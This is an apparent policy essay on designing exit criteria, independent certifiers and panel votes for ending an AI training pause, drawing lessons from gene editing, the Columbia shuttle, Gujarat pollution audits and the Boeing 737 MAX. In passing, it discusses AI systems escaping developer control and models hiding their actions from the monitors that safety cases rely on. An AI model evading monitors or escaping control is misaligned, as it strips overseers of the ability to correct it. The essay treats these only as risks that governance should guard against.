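The procedure for accepting a safety case is more developed than anything OpenAI described in August. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee and auditors get access to the document. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should be ready to pause all affected training.

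When each reviewer has a separate veto, a run must satisfy the most cautious one. If the three reviewers had readiness thresholds of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the run would go ahead only at 0.90. But if all three shared the developer's threshold of 0.47, they would still approve it at that level. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi objects that the vetoes sit at one level of management, and would also give them to the board and to technical staff. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of known dangers.

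An outsider with access could easily check whether a dissent report exists and whether the reviewers approved. It is much harder to check whether the argument is sound, and a requirement such as monitoring with "high recall" (missing little) needs a figure before an auditor can say that a company has failed it. The commitment to outside scrutiny also needs firmer wording. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, which means it could skip the review without breaking the rule.

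A dissent report also depends on an employee being willing to write a damaging one. Early in October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way the company handled this had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but even if OpenAI is, an employee who is unsure what the rules allow may write a milder report.

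### Criteria without a judge

Heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in ways their descendants can inherit, is a case where scientists published criteria but gave nobody the job of applying them. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies of science organised an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

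The statement did not define which society it meant, or specify how large a majority would make a broad consensus or who would announce that one existed. Opponents could therefore always argue that the consensus was missing, and supporters could argue that a few opinion polls or public meetings had established it. In effect, the condition was close to a ban for those who respected it and barely constrained anyone else.

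The American academies' 2017 report, *Human Genome Editing*, gave a longer and more specific list. Clinical trials might be permissible if, among other things, there were no reasonable alternatives, the purpose was to prevent a serious disease, and researchers changed the gene only to a version that is common in the population and associated with ordinary health. The report also recommended strict oversight and as much openness as patients' privacy allowed. It replaced the earlier requirement for a societal consensus with continuing public participation.

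In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, because the girls' father carried the virus. He claimed to have met the published criteria. HIV infection is a serious disease with no vaccine, so on a generous reading he could defend parts of the claim.

Other scientists rejected it within days and used the list to explain why. Clinics already had a safe way of preparing sperm from men with HIV, so the father's infection did not threaten the embryos and there was a reasonable alternative to editing them. The changes He made did not reproduce the natural variant that protects some people, and nobody knew what effects they would have. He had also worked in secret. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

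The more detailed criteria made the violation obvious once it was public, but could not prevent it, because the person who wanted to proceed also applied them. In 2020, an international commission of the academies tried to correct both faults. It limited the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, and defined "serious" as causing severe illness or early death. It also proposed a standing international panel of scientists to assess whether the technique was ready. An AI company that certified its own compliance with a published list would be judging its own work, as He did, although a violation would be harder to hide because a large training run involves many employees and uses a great deal of electricity.

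### Fifteen conditions for the space shuttle

NASA went through a much more orderly version of the same process after it lost the space shuttle Columbia. During the launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from the external fuel tank and broke the front edge of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air melted the wing from inside. All seven astronauts died, and NASA stopped flying its shuttles.

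In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and marked 15 of them as steps to complete before the next flight, so those 15 served as exit conditions. A different body, the Return to Flight Task Group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, judged whether NASA had met them. NASA's administrator had set up the group, which is a weakness because the agency chose its own assessor.

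The group's working method partly made up for this. Eighteen months before the next launch, the Return to Flight Task Group (2004) published what it expected from NASA and its first measures for judging when the work was complete. Its final report gave the board's original wording for each condition, followed by the group's interpretation, an account of NASA's work and a verdict. Readers who thought the group had softened a condition could compare its interpretation with the original wording.

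The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) announced on 28 June that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 conditions. Several of these were easy to judge. The catchers that hold spent bolts when the booster rockets separate had a safety factor of 0.956 instead of the required 1.4, so NASA redesigned them. Staff began working in pairs whenever they sealed a part of the shuttle before flight. To meet other conditions, NASA added cameras on the ground, in aircraft and on the shuttle.

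The three that NASA had not fully met were to stop the tank shedding debris, to strengthen the shuttle against impacts, and to develop reliable repairs in orbit. These concerned the cause of the accident and the main defences against a repeat, so meeting 12 out of 15 did not make the shuttle 80 percent ready. The group warned that the scorecard did not give a complete picture.

The board had told NASA to begin an aggressive programme to eliminate all debris shedding. NASA could have met the literal condition on the day it began the programme. If the condition meant that the tank must shed nothing, NASA could never have met it, since the task group concluded that the tank would always shed some debris. The group judged NASA against the board's intent and found that it had fallen short. Harwood (2005) reported in *Board* that panel members attributed the shortfall as much to the wording, and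 to better knowledge of how easily debris could damage the shuttle, as to any lack of effort.

A limit on the size of the debris would have been possible to meet and easier to check. But NASA had already given its tank engineers figures for how much debris was allowable, and they had worked diligently to meet them. Later research showed that the figures did not match what the shuttle could survive.

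The task group also let progress on one condition make up for a shortfall on another. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), it found major progress on the debris hazards and much less on repairs, but considered repairs less necessary because of the progress on debris. This is reasonable if that progress is real, but if it isn't, both defences fail together.

The group declined to say whether the shuttle was safe to fly and left the decision to Michael Griffin, who by then ran NASA. Covey said he would be willing to fly on it. Griffin went ahead, and Discovery took off on 26 July 2005. About two minutes later, a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound broke away from the tank but missed the shuttle. Engineers had expected the largest pieces to weigh about a tenth of a pound, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. NASA grounded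 the fleet again the next day, while Discovery was still in orbit. The crew landed safely in August, and the next shuttle flew in July 2006.

The foam came from a part of the tank that NASA had decided not to change, so the failure fell under the first unmet condition. Seven members of the task group attached a statement to its final report criticising NASA's leadership and the rigour of its work. This counts against Griffin's decision, but there is also a case for it. NASA had described the flight as a test, though the task group pointed out that it was planned just as much to supply the International Space Station. Nobody could reproduce the forces of a launch on the ground, so NASA could get some of the evidence only by flying. And if debris had crippled Discovery, the crew could have waited on the station for another shuttle to rescue them, so such damage was less dangerous than it had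 been for Columbia.

The cameras NASA had installed to meet the board's conditions recorded the foam coming off. Because NASA had fully met the camera conditions, it learned within a day that it had failed another one, and it could halt flights again before anyone was hurt. Someone who wants to end an AI pause with some criteria unmet might therefore still allow no exceptions to the criteria on monitoring and on the ability to shut a system down. But NASA got a second chance because the foam missed the wing, and an escaped AI system might not allow one.

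Griffin faced a similar choice before the flight in July 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally advised against launching because of other foam on the tank. He overruled them and gave his reasons in public, and the flight went well. The criteria did not stop him on either occasion, but they made clear which risks he had accepted and that he was responsible.

### Making a rule out of "broad scientific consensus"

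As a rule, the "broad scientific consensus" in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement lacks a group of scientists, a question for them, a majority and a way of dealing with disagreement. A modest first draft might apply to a tenfold increase in a training limit of 10^24 FLOP:

A panel of 30 scientists votes on whether companies can safely train models with up to 10^25 FLOP. The condition is met if at least 24 vote yes. Members who vote no publish a dissent report.

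People would argue first about the word "safely". Finke points out that some experts and governments may care most about unemployment and others about AI systems that escape control, and that a government may be more or less cautious than the panel. Two panel members could agree on every fact and still vote differently. The decider should therefore specify the danger and the acceptable risk, and leave the panel to estimate whether the risk is below that level. For example, the panel could be asked whether, under safeguards listed in an annex, there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of the new models escapes its developer's control within three years and causes at least 1,000 deaths.

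No test can directly measure a chance that small. The panel would have to estimate it from things it can observe, such as how often outside teams break the containment, and the rule should require the panel to publish its reasoning. Finke suggests instead asking narrower questions that the signatories consider central to safety, much as mathematicians publish lists of unsolved problems. The answers would be easier to check, but the panel could get every one right and still miss a danger that was not on the list.

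Requiring 24 votes out of 30 also makes the panel vulnerable to members who will always vote no. Suppose that 90 percent of impartial experts would vote yes on the evidence. If all 30 members are drawn independently from these impartial experts, the panel approves with a probability of 97 percent. If five of the seats go to people who will always vote no, the probability falls to 27 percent. The table compares this with a requirement of 20 votes, and with a case in which only 70 percent of impartial experts would vote yes.

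| Impartial experts who would vote yes | Members with a fixed vote | Chance of approval with 24 votes needed | Chance of approval with 20 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 97% | Over 99% |
| 90% | Five always vote no | 27% | 97% |
| 70% | None | 16% | 73% |
| 70% | Five always vote yes | 34% | 90% |

Requiring a large majority lets a small group prolong the pause. A lower threshold protects against that group but will often end the pause when nearly a third of impartial experts are unconvinced. The decider has to judge whether 70 percent is a broad consensus, and people with fixed votes need to be kept off the panel whatever the threshold. Real experts read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so a large majority is weaker evidence than it would be if they voted independently.

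A party that wants to resume could also improve its odds by calling a new vote whenever it likes. If the votes were independent, a panel with a 16 percent chance of approving each time would have a 58 percent chance of approving at least once in five votes. Members who mostly remember their earlier reasons would change their votes less than independence implies, but pressure on them would grow with each round. Abstentions matter too, because if six members stay away, 20 yes votes are 83 percent of the votes cast but only 67 percent of the seats.

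A second draft would close most of these gaps:

- The decider sets the danger, the period and the acceptable risk before the panel meets.
- The panel receives the safety case and the outside test results, and says in its verdict what evidence it asked for and did not get.
- At least 24 of the 30 seats must vote yes, and an abstention counts as a no.
- Each member who votes no has 30 days to give reasons and name an observation that would change their mind. The panel replies within another 30 days, and both texts go to the decider with the verdict.
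- A new vote requires new evidence, which the party asking for it must describe.

The dissent report does most to separate caution from stalling, because dissenting members must say in it what observation would change their vote. If a member wants a particular attack repeated by a second team, the preparation bodies can arrange that. A member who can't name any observation has admitted that evidence won't affect their vote. Someone determined to block an exit could still ask for something impossible, such as proof that no model will ever misbehave, but the deadline stops them from delaying the verdict, and readers of the report can see that the demand can't be met.

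The annex is a weak point even in this version. Whoever writes its list of safeguards can make the question easy or hard to answer yes to, and a company could follow the list exactly while changing something the list leaves out. The approval should therefore lapse if the company's practice departs from what the panel examined, as OpenAI's guidelines require for training when a new problem undermines the safety case.

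### Who may change the criteria

Some criteria will turn out to be wrong, as NASA's debris figures were, so a pause needs a way to amend them. The certifier is a poor choice to make the amendments because it would be tempted to tighten a condition at the last minute, while developers would be tempted to loosen one. OpenAI expects its guidelines for safety cases to change as it learns. That is sensible for an internal practice, but applied to exit conditions it would let a company relax one that it was failing to meet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. If that body wrote the exit conditions, the companies that gain from resuming would also control the amendments.

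Altman and Brockman propose letting the limits on AI capability move as confidence in safety techniques grows, and they believe society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass people. InfoCom notes that they do not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

The shuttle offers a better model. The accident board wrote the conditions, the task group could interpret but not change them, and NASA could only comply or fall short. When President George W. Bush decided to retire the shuttles by 2010, NASA dropped its long-term plan to strengthen them because few remaining flights would benefit. If NASA had been able to amend the conditions, it could have deleted that one and reported full compliance. Instead, the task group recorded the failure and the reason for it, and NASA had to openly defend accepting the risk.

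The decider should have the power to amend the exit criteria, by a majority at least as large as the one that adopted them. Certifiers, developers and preparation bodies could propose changes, with reasons, and the old wording would stay in print next to the new. Timing matters as much as the vote, because either side might try to move the standard once it could guess the result of a review. The decider could prevent this by freezing the criteria from six months before each review until the review was over.

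The freeze needs one exception, for dangers unknown when the decider adopted the criteria. If researchers discovered during the freeze that models could hide their actions from the monitors a safety case relied on, holding the certifier to the old text would be reckless. Anyone invoking the exception would have to publish the new finding and show that the existing criteria miss it, so that a judge who just wanted more time could not use it. Relaxing a criterion can always wait until after the review, because waiting causes only a few months of delay.

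## Choosing and paying an independent certifier

An exit condition constrains a certifier only if applying it honestly won't harm the certifier. In the threshold model, any private gain or loss from a restart moves a judge away from the public's threshold of 0.90. The terms of the job should therefore keep the certifier's income, position and prospects the same whether it approves or refuses a restart.

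### Who appoints and who pays

The simplest arrangement is for an AI company to choose its own certifier, as companies choose their accountants. The company knows which outsiders can understand its systems, and it will open its records more readily to people it trusts. But a certifier that refuses a restart may lose the next contract, and the company can look for a more lenient one. Regulators can face the same problem. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would supervise it. That office had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the lenders it oversaw. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

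If a government appoints the certifier, companies can't shop around for a lenient one, but the certifier then depends on a government with its own interests. If companies, governments and critics of AI appoint the certifier jointly, each can block a candidate it considers hostile, but each can also prolong the pause by blocking every candidate. Drawing a name at random from a list of qualified teams prevents anyone from choosing the winner, although whoever writes the list still decides which teams are eligible.

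In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, defends charging fees for evaluations. It wants evaluators to be paid fairly and the field to follow the example of larger, established industries, with conflict-of-interest rules to protect evaluators' judgement. Fees grow with the work, so they can support enough testers to examine several companies at once.

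METR, one of the two groups that examined OpenAI's monitoring, relies on donations instead. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept extensive free access to the companies' models, which it needs for its tests. The rule on employees used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that METR would take employees' donations if they made up less than half its funding and none came from senior decision-makers.

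Donors can stop giving, and those who give because they fear AI may be disappointed by a reassuring verdict, which could bias the certifier toward certifying too late. Barnes also reported that fundraising limited METR's recruitment because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Taxes avoid dependence on companies or donors, but the government that sets the budget may also want a particular answer. A levy on AI companies that goes into a common fund still takes money from the industry, but it breaks the link between a particular company and its certifier.

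### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these choices comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, western India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent the regulator a report. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

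The rules barred an auditor from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports. But some auditors evidently never took the measurements for their reports. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

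- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within two weeks of the audit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
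- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could check the accuracy of both groups of auditors. Auditors under the old system had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. These auditors had apparently invented figures that would pass without looking too good. They put 73 percent of their particle readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19 percent of the back-checks fell.

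Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut this share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39 percent of the particle readings still fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, the researchers surveyed both groups and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in these plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

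Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because with higher pay alone plants could still bribe auditors, and with back-checks alone a reputation for leniency would still help auditors get more work. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but it did not come from the random assignment.

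### Gujarat's lessons for AI

Paying from a common fund is the easiest change to copy. AI companies could pay a levy in proportion to their computing power, and the fund could pay certifiers a fee that both sides know in advance. Gujarat's auditors tended to favour their clients, so the experiment had to correct only a bias towards approval, but paying a certifier only while an AI pause lasted would create a bias towards refusal. A contract for a set number of reviews, including some after training restarts, would remove most of that bias.

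Random assignment is harder because only a few teams can assess a frontier AI company, whereas the experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If the list had three teams, a company could curry favor with all of them. Drawing the name shortly before the review would leave less time for this, but the chosen team would also have less time to learn the company's systems.

A back-check works only if a second team can measure the same thing. An outside team can repeat an attempt to break out of a training environment, but no measurement comparable to a pollution reading shows whether a model will behave as its developers intend. Back-checks would also have to be more frequent. If each reading has a separate one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents ten readings has about an 11 percent chance of escaping all checks (0.8 to the tenth power). At the same rate, a certifier who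 signs one false certificate would have an 80 percent chance of escaping. Since an AI pause may need only a few certificates, a second team should examine the main evidence behind every one.

The decider could also test the certifier by planting a known weakness in a training environment's monitors and seeing whether the certifier reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes this kind of test for other inspectors. A certifier that doesn't report the weakness may be careless, biased or short of access, and the decider would have reason to find out which before trusting its verdict.

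Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because plants expected the regulator to act on them. An honest certifier would have much less effect on an AI company that could restart after being refused certification and lose only some goodwill.

### Dismissal and the Boeing 737 MAX

Anyone who can dismiss a certifier can influence its verdicts, even without using that power. A company may have legitimate reasons to want a certifier removed, such as leaked secrets or poor work, but it could take these complaints to a separate body. A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct defined in advance, protects a certifier better than a contract that either side can end at will. A fixed term also makes a bad certifier harder to replace, so it should not be much longer than a few reviews.

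The aircraft maker Boeing shows the risk of using certifiers who work for the company they judge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. From 2009, these employees at Boeing belonged to an office inside the company, which had about 1,500 members and roughly 45 FAA staff overseeing it. The FAA once chose these employees itself, but under the newer arrangement Boeing's managers chose them.

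When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to this office, according to the US transport department's inspector general. The delegated plans covered much of the work on MCAS, new flight software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor suggested it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing at first described a version that could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but not all the FAA engineers who needed to know learned of the change.

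In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to force down two aircraft, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. A congressional committee that investigated the crashes obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing's certification office, in which 39 percent of the employees who answered reported undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request, so the pressure had reached the regulator too.

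The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other regulators had done so. The grounding resembled a pause that an interested party was pressing to end. Boeing repeatedly told investors and airlines that it expected approval by the end of the year, and it kept building aircraft it could not deliver. In November the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told his staff to take all the time they needed. On 12 December he met Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. The FAA told Congress that Boeing's timetable was unrealistic and that some of the company's public statements seemed intended to force the agency to move faster. Boeing announced a halt to production a few days later and dismissed Muilenburg before the end of the month.

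The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 20 months after it began. In the meantime it took back much of the work it had delegated, keeping all approvals of the redesigned flight controls for itself and inspecting each new MAX before delivery, a job it had previously shared with Boeing. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual members of offices like Boeing's, forbade companies to interfere with them, and limited delegation where a critical design feature was new. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing sign off some new aircraft again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

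Boeing's publicity had little effect because the aircraft could not legally carry passengers until the FAA approved its return. A regulator that had to act to keep the MAX on the ground would have been in a much weaker position, and so would a certifier if AI training could resume unless it objected. The twenty-month grounding may have been longer than necessary, since officials blamed for two crashes had good reason to avoid a third. But it ended only after engineers who did not work for Boeing had examined the redesign.

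For an AI pause, the MCAS case suggests that the certifier should delegate routine testing to the developer but keep the judgements on which safety depends. The developer should also have to report every change made to a system after the certifier has examined it, because MCAS became more dangerous after it was first described. An AI model can change much faster than an aircraft.

### What the certifier may see and publish

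Anthropic gave METR limited material for its first reviews. For one of them, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a report that included five passages missing from the public version. METR could use this material to check Anthropic's reasoning but not to look for evidence that Anthropic had left out.

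In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access closer to an employee's. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI made the same promise. Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

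Thezvi argues that the commitment has not entirely held up in practice, because companies have intellectual property to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. Companies also have security reasons to withhold some material. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for using public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May through a system it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but regards both incidents as near misses. A certifier that held the secrets of several AI companies would be a much more attractive target. It could avoid some of this danger by examining the most sensitive material on the companies' own premises and taking away only notes.

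Access helps the public little if the certifier can't report its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes evaluators as a way for the company to be accountable for decisions that depend on information it can't publish. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. At the upper two levels, Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.

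An early test came on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research, under an arrangement that predated the embedded evaluators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that the company's public report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

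Although these findings were unwelcome and came at an awkward time, Anthropic did not stop METR publishing them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster and increase the danger.

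Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues the opposite in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She says companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outside groups should produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then form their own opinion and judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator.

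Both arguments would apply during a pause. A demonstration that a new training method is safe might reveal the method, but if the public saw only a certificate, it would have to trust the certifier completely. The decider could receive the whole report and give it to a second team with the same security clearance. The public could receive a redacted version with a list of what was missing. The laboratories that assess American nuclear weapons already send their reports to the President unaltered. Someone other than the company would have to rule on disputed redactions, because the company could otherwise remove evidence against itself.

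Evaluators may also need protection from the companies they examine. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop whose participants called for "safe harbors", legal protections for outsiders who test AI systems. An invited certifier has a contract, but outside researchers who find a flaw after the certifier has approved a restart may not have one.

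### The next job and the false certificate

A certifier's staff who hope to work for an AI company have a stake in the verdict even if the certifier itself has none. American law addresses a similar problem in accounting by barring a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's senior finance executives worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year.

A ban on joining an AI company for a year or two after a review would reduce this interest, but it would also discourage the best candidates from becoming certifiers. The fund could pay people during the ban. This would be expensive, but far less so than a delay is for an AI company. A permanent ban would protect best against this interest but would probably attract the weakest applicants. The rules should also cover certifiers who used to work at an AI company, since they may be judging their own work or hold shares that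 rise when training resumes.

Liability could discourage dishonest certificates. In the threshold model, a certifier who gains 2 from a restart approves at a 70 percent chance of readiness. The penalty for certifying a world that turns out not to be ready would have to be 20 to bring that threshold back to 90 percent, because a certificate issued at that threshold has a one in ten chance of being wrong, which makes the expected penalty equal to the gain. A small penalty would therefore do little, and a large one might bankrupt a nonprofit.

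The same penalty could also make a certifier with no private gain too cautious. It would approve only at a confidence of 0.967 or higher, because it would pay for a wrong approval but never for a wrong refusal. And after a catastrophe, there might be no court to collect the penalty.

For these reasons it makes more sense to punish false statements than bad outcomes. A certifier would be liable for claiming to have run tests it skipped, or for leaving out a flaw it knew about, even if no harm followed. It would not be liable for harm if it had followed the procedure and reported its doubts. US courts already protect regulators in this way to some extent. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that families could not sue the FAA over a fatal fire on a Boeing 707 whose design the agency had approved after only spot checks, because Congress had left such decisions to the agency's discretion.

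A certificate should not remove the company's own liability. If it did, companies would have reason to buy one for the legal protection alone, which would increase the pressure on whoever issues it. Amodei similarly says of AI legislation in general, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that obeying the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits.

### Who could refuse a restart now

None of the bodies and proposals in the table could stop an AI company resuming training after it had paused.

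| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | What could follow a bad finding | Could it refuse a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's consent | A public report, with redactions | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | A report, with narrower rights to publish | No |
| OpenAI's outside reviewers | OpenAI | A report to the company and a public summary | No |
| American and British government AI institutes | The developer, by agreeing to a test | Advice to the developer and the government | No |
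| European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | The law | Limits on selling the model in Europe, or its recall | No, only restrict its sale |
| White House accord | Each company that signed | Whatever the company decides | No |
| California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025 | Developers, from bodies the state approves | Loss of a certificate and its legal benefits | No |
| California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025 | Developers, from a state register | Nothing automatic | No |

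Accenture's appointment shows how weak the current rules on independence are. Anthropic named the consulting firm its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work itself. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but a partner who wants the joint business to grow still has a reason to soften criticism.

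Amodei's comparison with banks also has limits. Bank supervisors work for government agencies that can order a bank to stop what it is doing. METR's power comes from publishing its findings, and under a voluntary arrangement Anthropic could end the access this depends on, although that would attract attention.

Government institutes have also depended on developers' cooperation. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an agreement under which developers could volunteer for tests and then choose whether to share the results with the US institute. Scale sells training data to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta, which Scale might have to evaluate, bought 49 percent of the company.

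The external auditor in the White House accord of September 2026 would have more standing than an occasional tester, because the companies publicly pledged to appoint one. But the accord is voluntary, so an auditor who objected to a restart could embarrass a signatory, though the company would still decide whether to restart.

The Californian bills deal with the quality of certifiers more than their power. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. Developers without a certificate could still train. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would help a decider list candidates. As with the Californian bills, it is worth asking whether a failed audit under Illinois's SB 315 would stop the training run or only be recorded. Of the recent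 proposals, Amodei's outline for a federal law goes furthest, because its regulator could block training inside a company.

### When every expert has an interest

Critics of any certifier will say that the people who understand frontier AI already work for AI companies, hope to, or depend on donors who fear them. This is partly true. METR uses the companies' models for free, and the companies offer salaries that a nonprofit can't match.

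The best answer comes from the Gujarat experiment, where some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. They had the same staff and training under both, yet they reported more truthfully when the central pool paid them and the colleges might check their work. Gujarat didn't need to find auditors without interests. A government could likewise use the experts it has and change what they gain from each verdict, although an AI specialist's hopes and friendships are harder to change than a fee.

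Experts with opposing interests can also check one another. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that the two companies published tests of each other's models in August 2025, and that each found faults in the other's. A rival has the skill to find a flaw and a commercial reason to look for one. But rivals who both want a pause to end might go easy on each other, and each might learn secrets from the test. They are therefore more useful for supplying evidence than for judging whether the conditions have been met.

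Some of the work doesn't need AI specialists. Security experts from banks or intelligence agencies can test a closed computer network by attacking it, and engineers from aviation or nuclear power can check whether an argument supports its conclusion. A team that combines them with a few AI researchers would depend less on the small group of specialists who might move to an AI company next year.

### Checking the officials

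A certifier would need government backing to refuse a restart, and its officials could abuse that power. They could delay one company to help another, demand political favours in return for approval, or prolong the pause to avoid being blamed for a disaster. The 737 MAX investigations found that FAA managers had favoured the company they regulated, so a state agency could also be biased towards approving a restart too early.

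Separating the certifier from the official who decides provides some protection, because if the certifier publishes its verdict first, the official has to overrule it openly. The law could require written reasons for overruling the certifier, whether to end a pause or to extend it. It could also bar officials from holding shares in AI companies and restrict their next jobs in the same way as the certifier's. An inspector general with access to the officials' messages could look for private contacts, as investigators eventually did at the FAA.

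A company should be able to challenge a refusal in court, because the official may have given false reasons or treated companies unequally. But a judge who could order training to resume would be making the official's decision with less technical knowledge. It would be safer to let the court cancel an unlawful refusal and send the decision back to the official with a short deadline, while the limits stay in force. This would delay a company with a good case by some weeks, but a mistaken restart might be impossible to undo.

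## Setting the review schedule, the votes and the default

An honest and independent certifier can still be wrong, and if it reviews the evidence alone and only once, probably nobody will notice the mistake. Staggered review reduces that risk, but its designer has to decide how many bodies must agree, how long they have, and what happens to the AI pause if they reach no decision.

### Restarting a nuclear site

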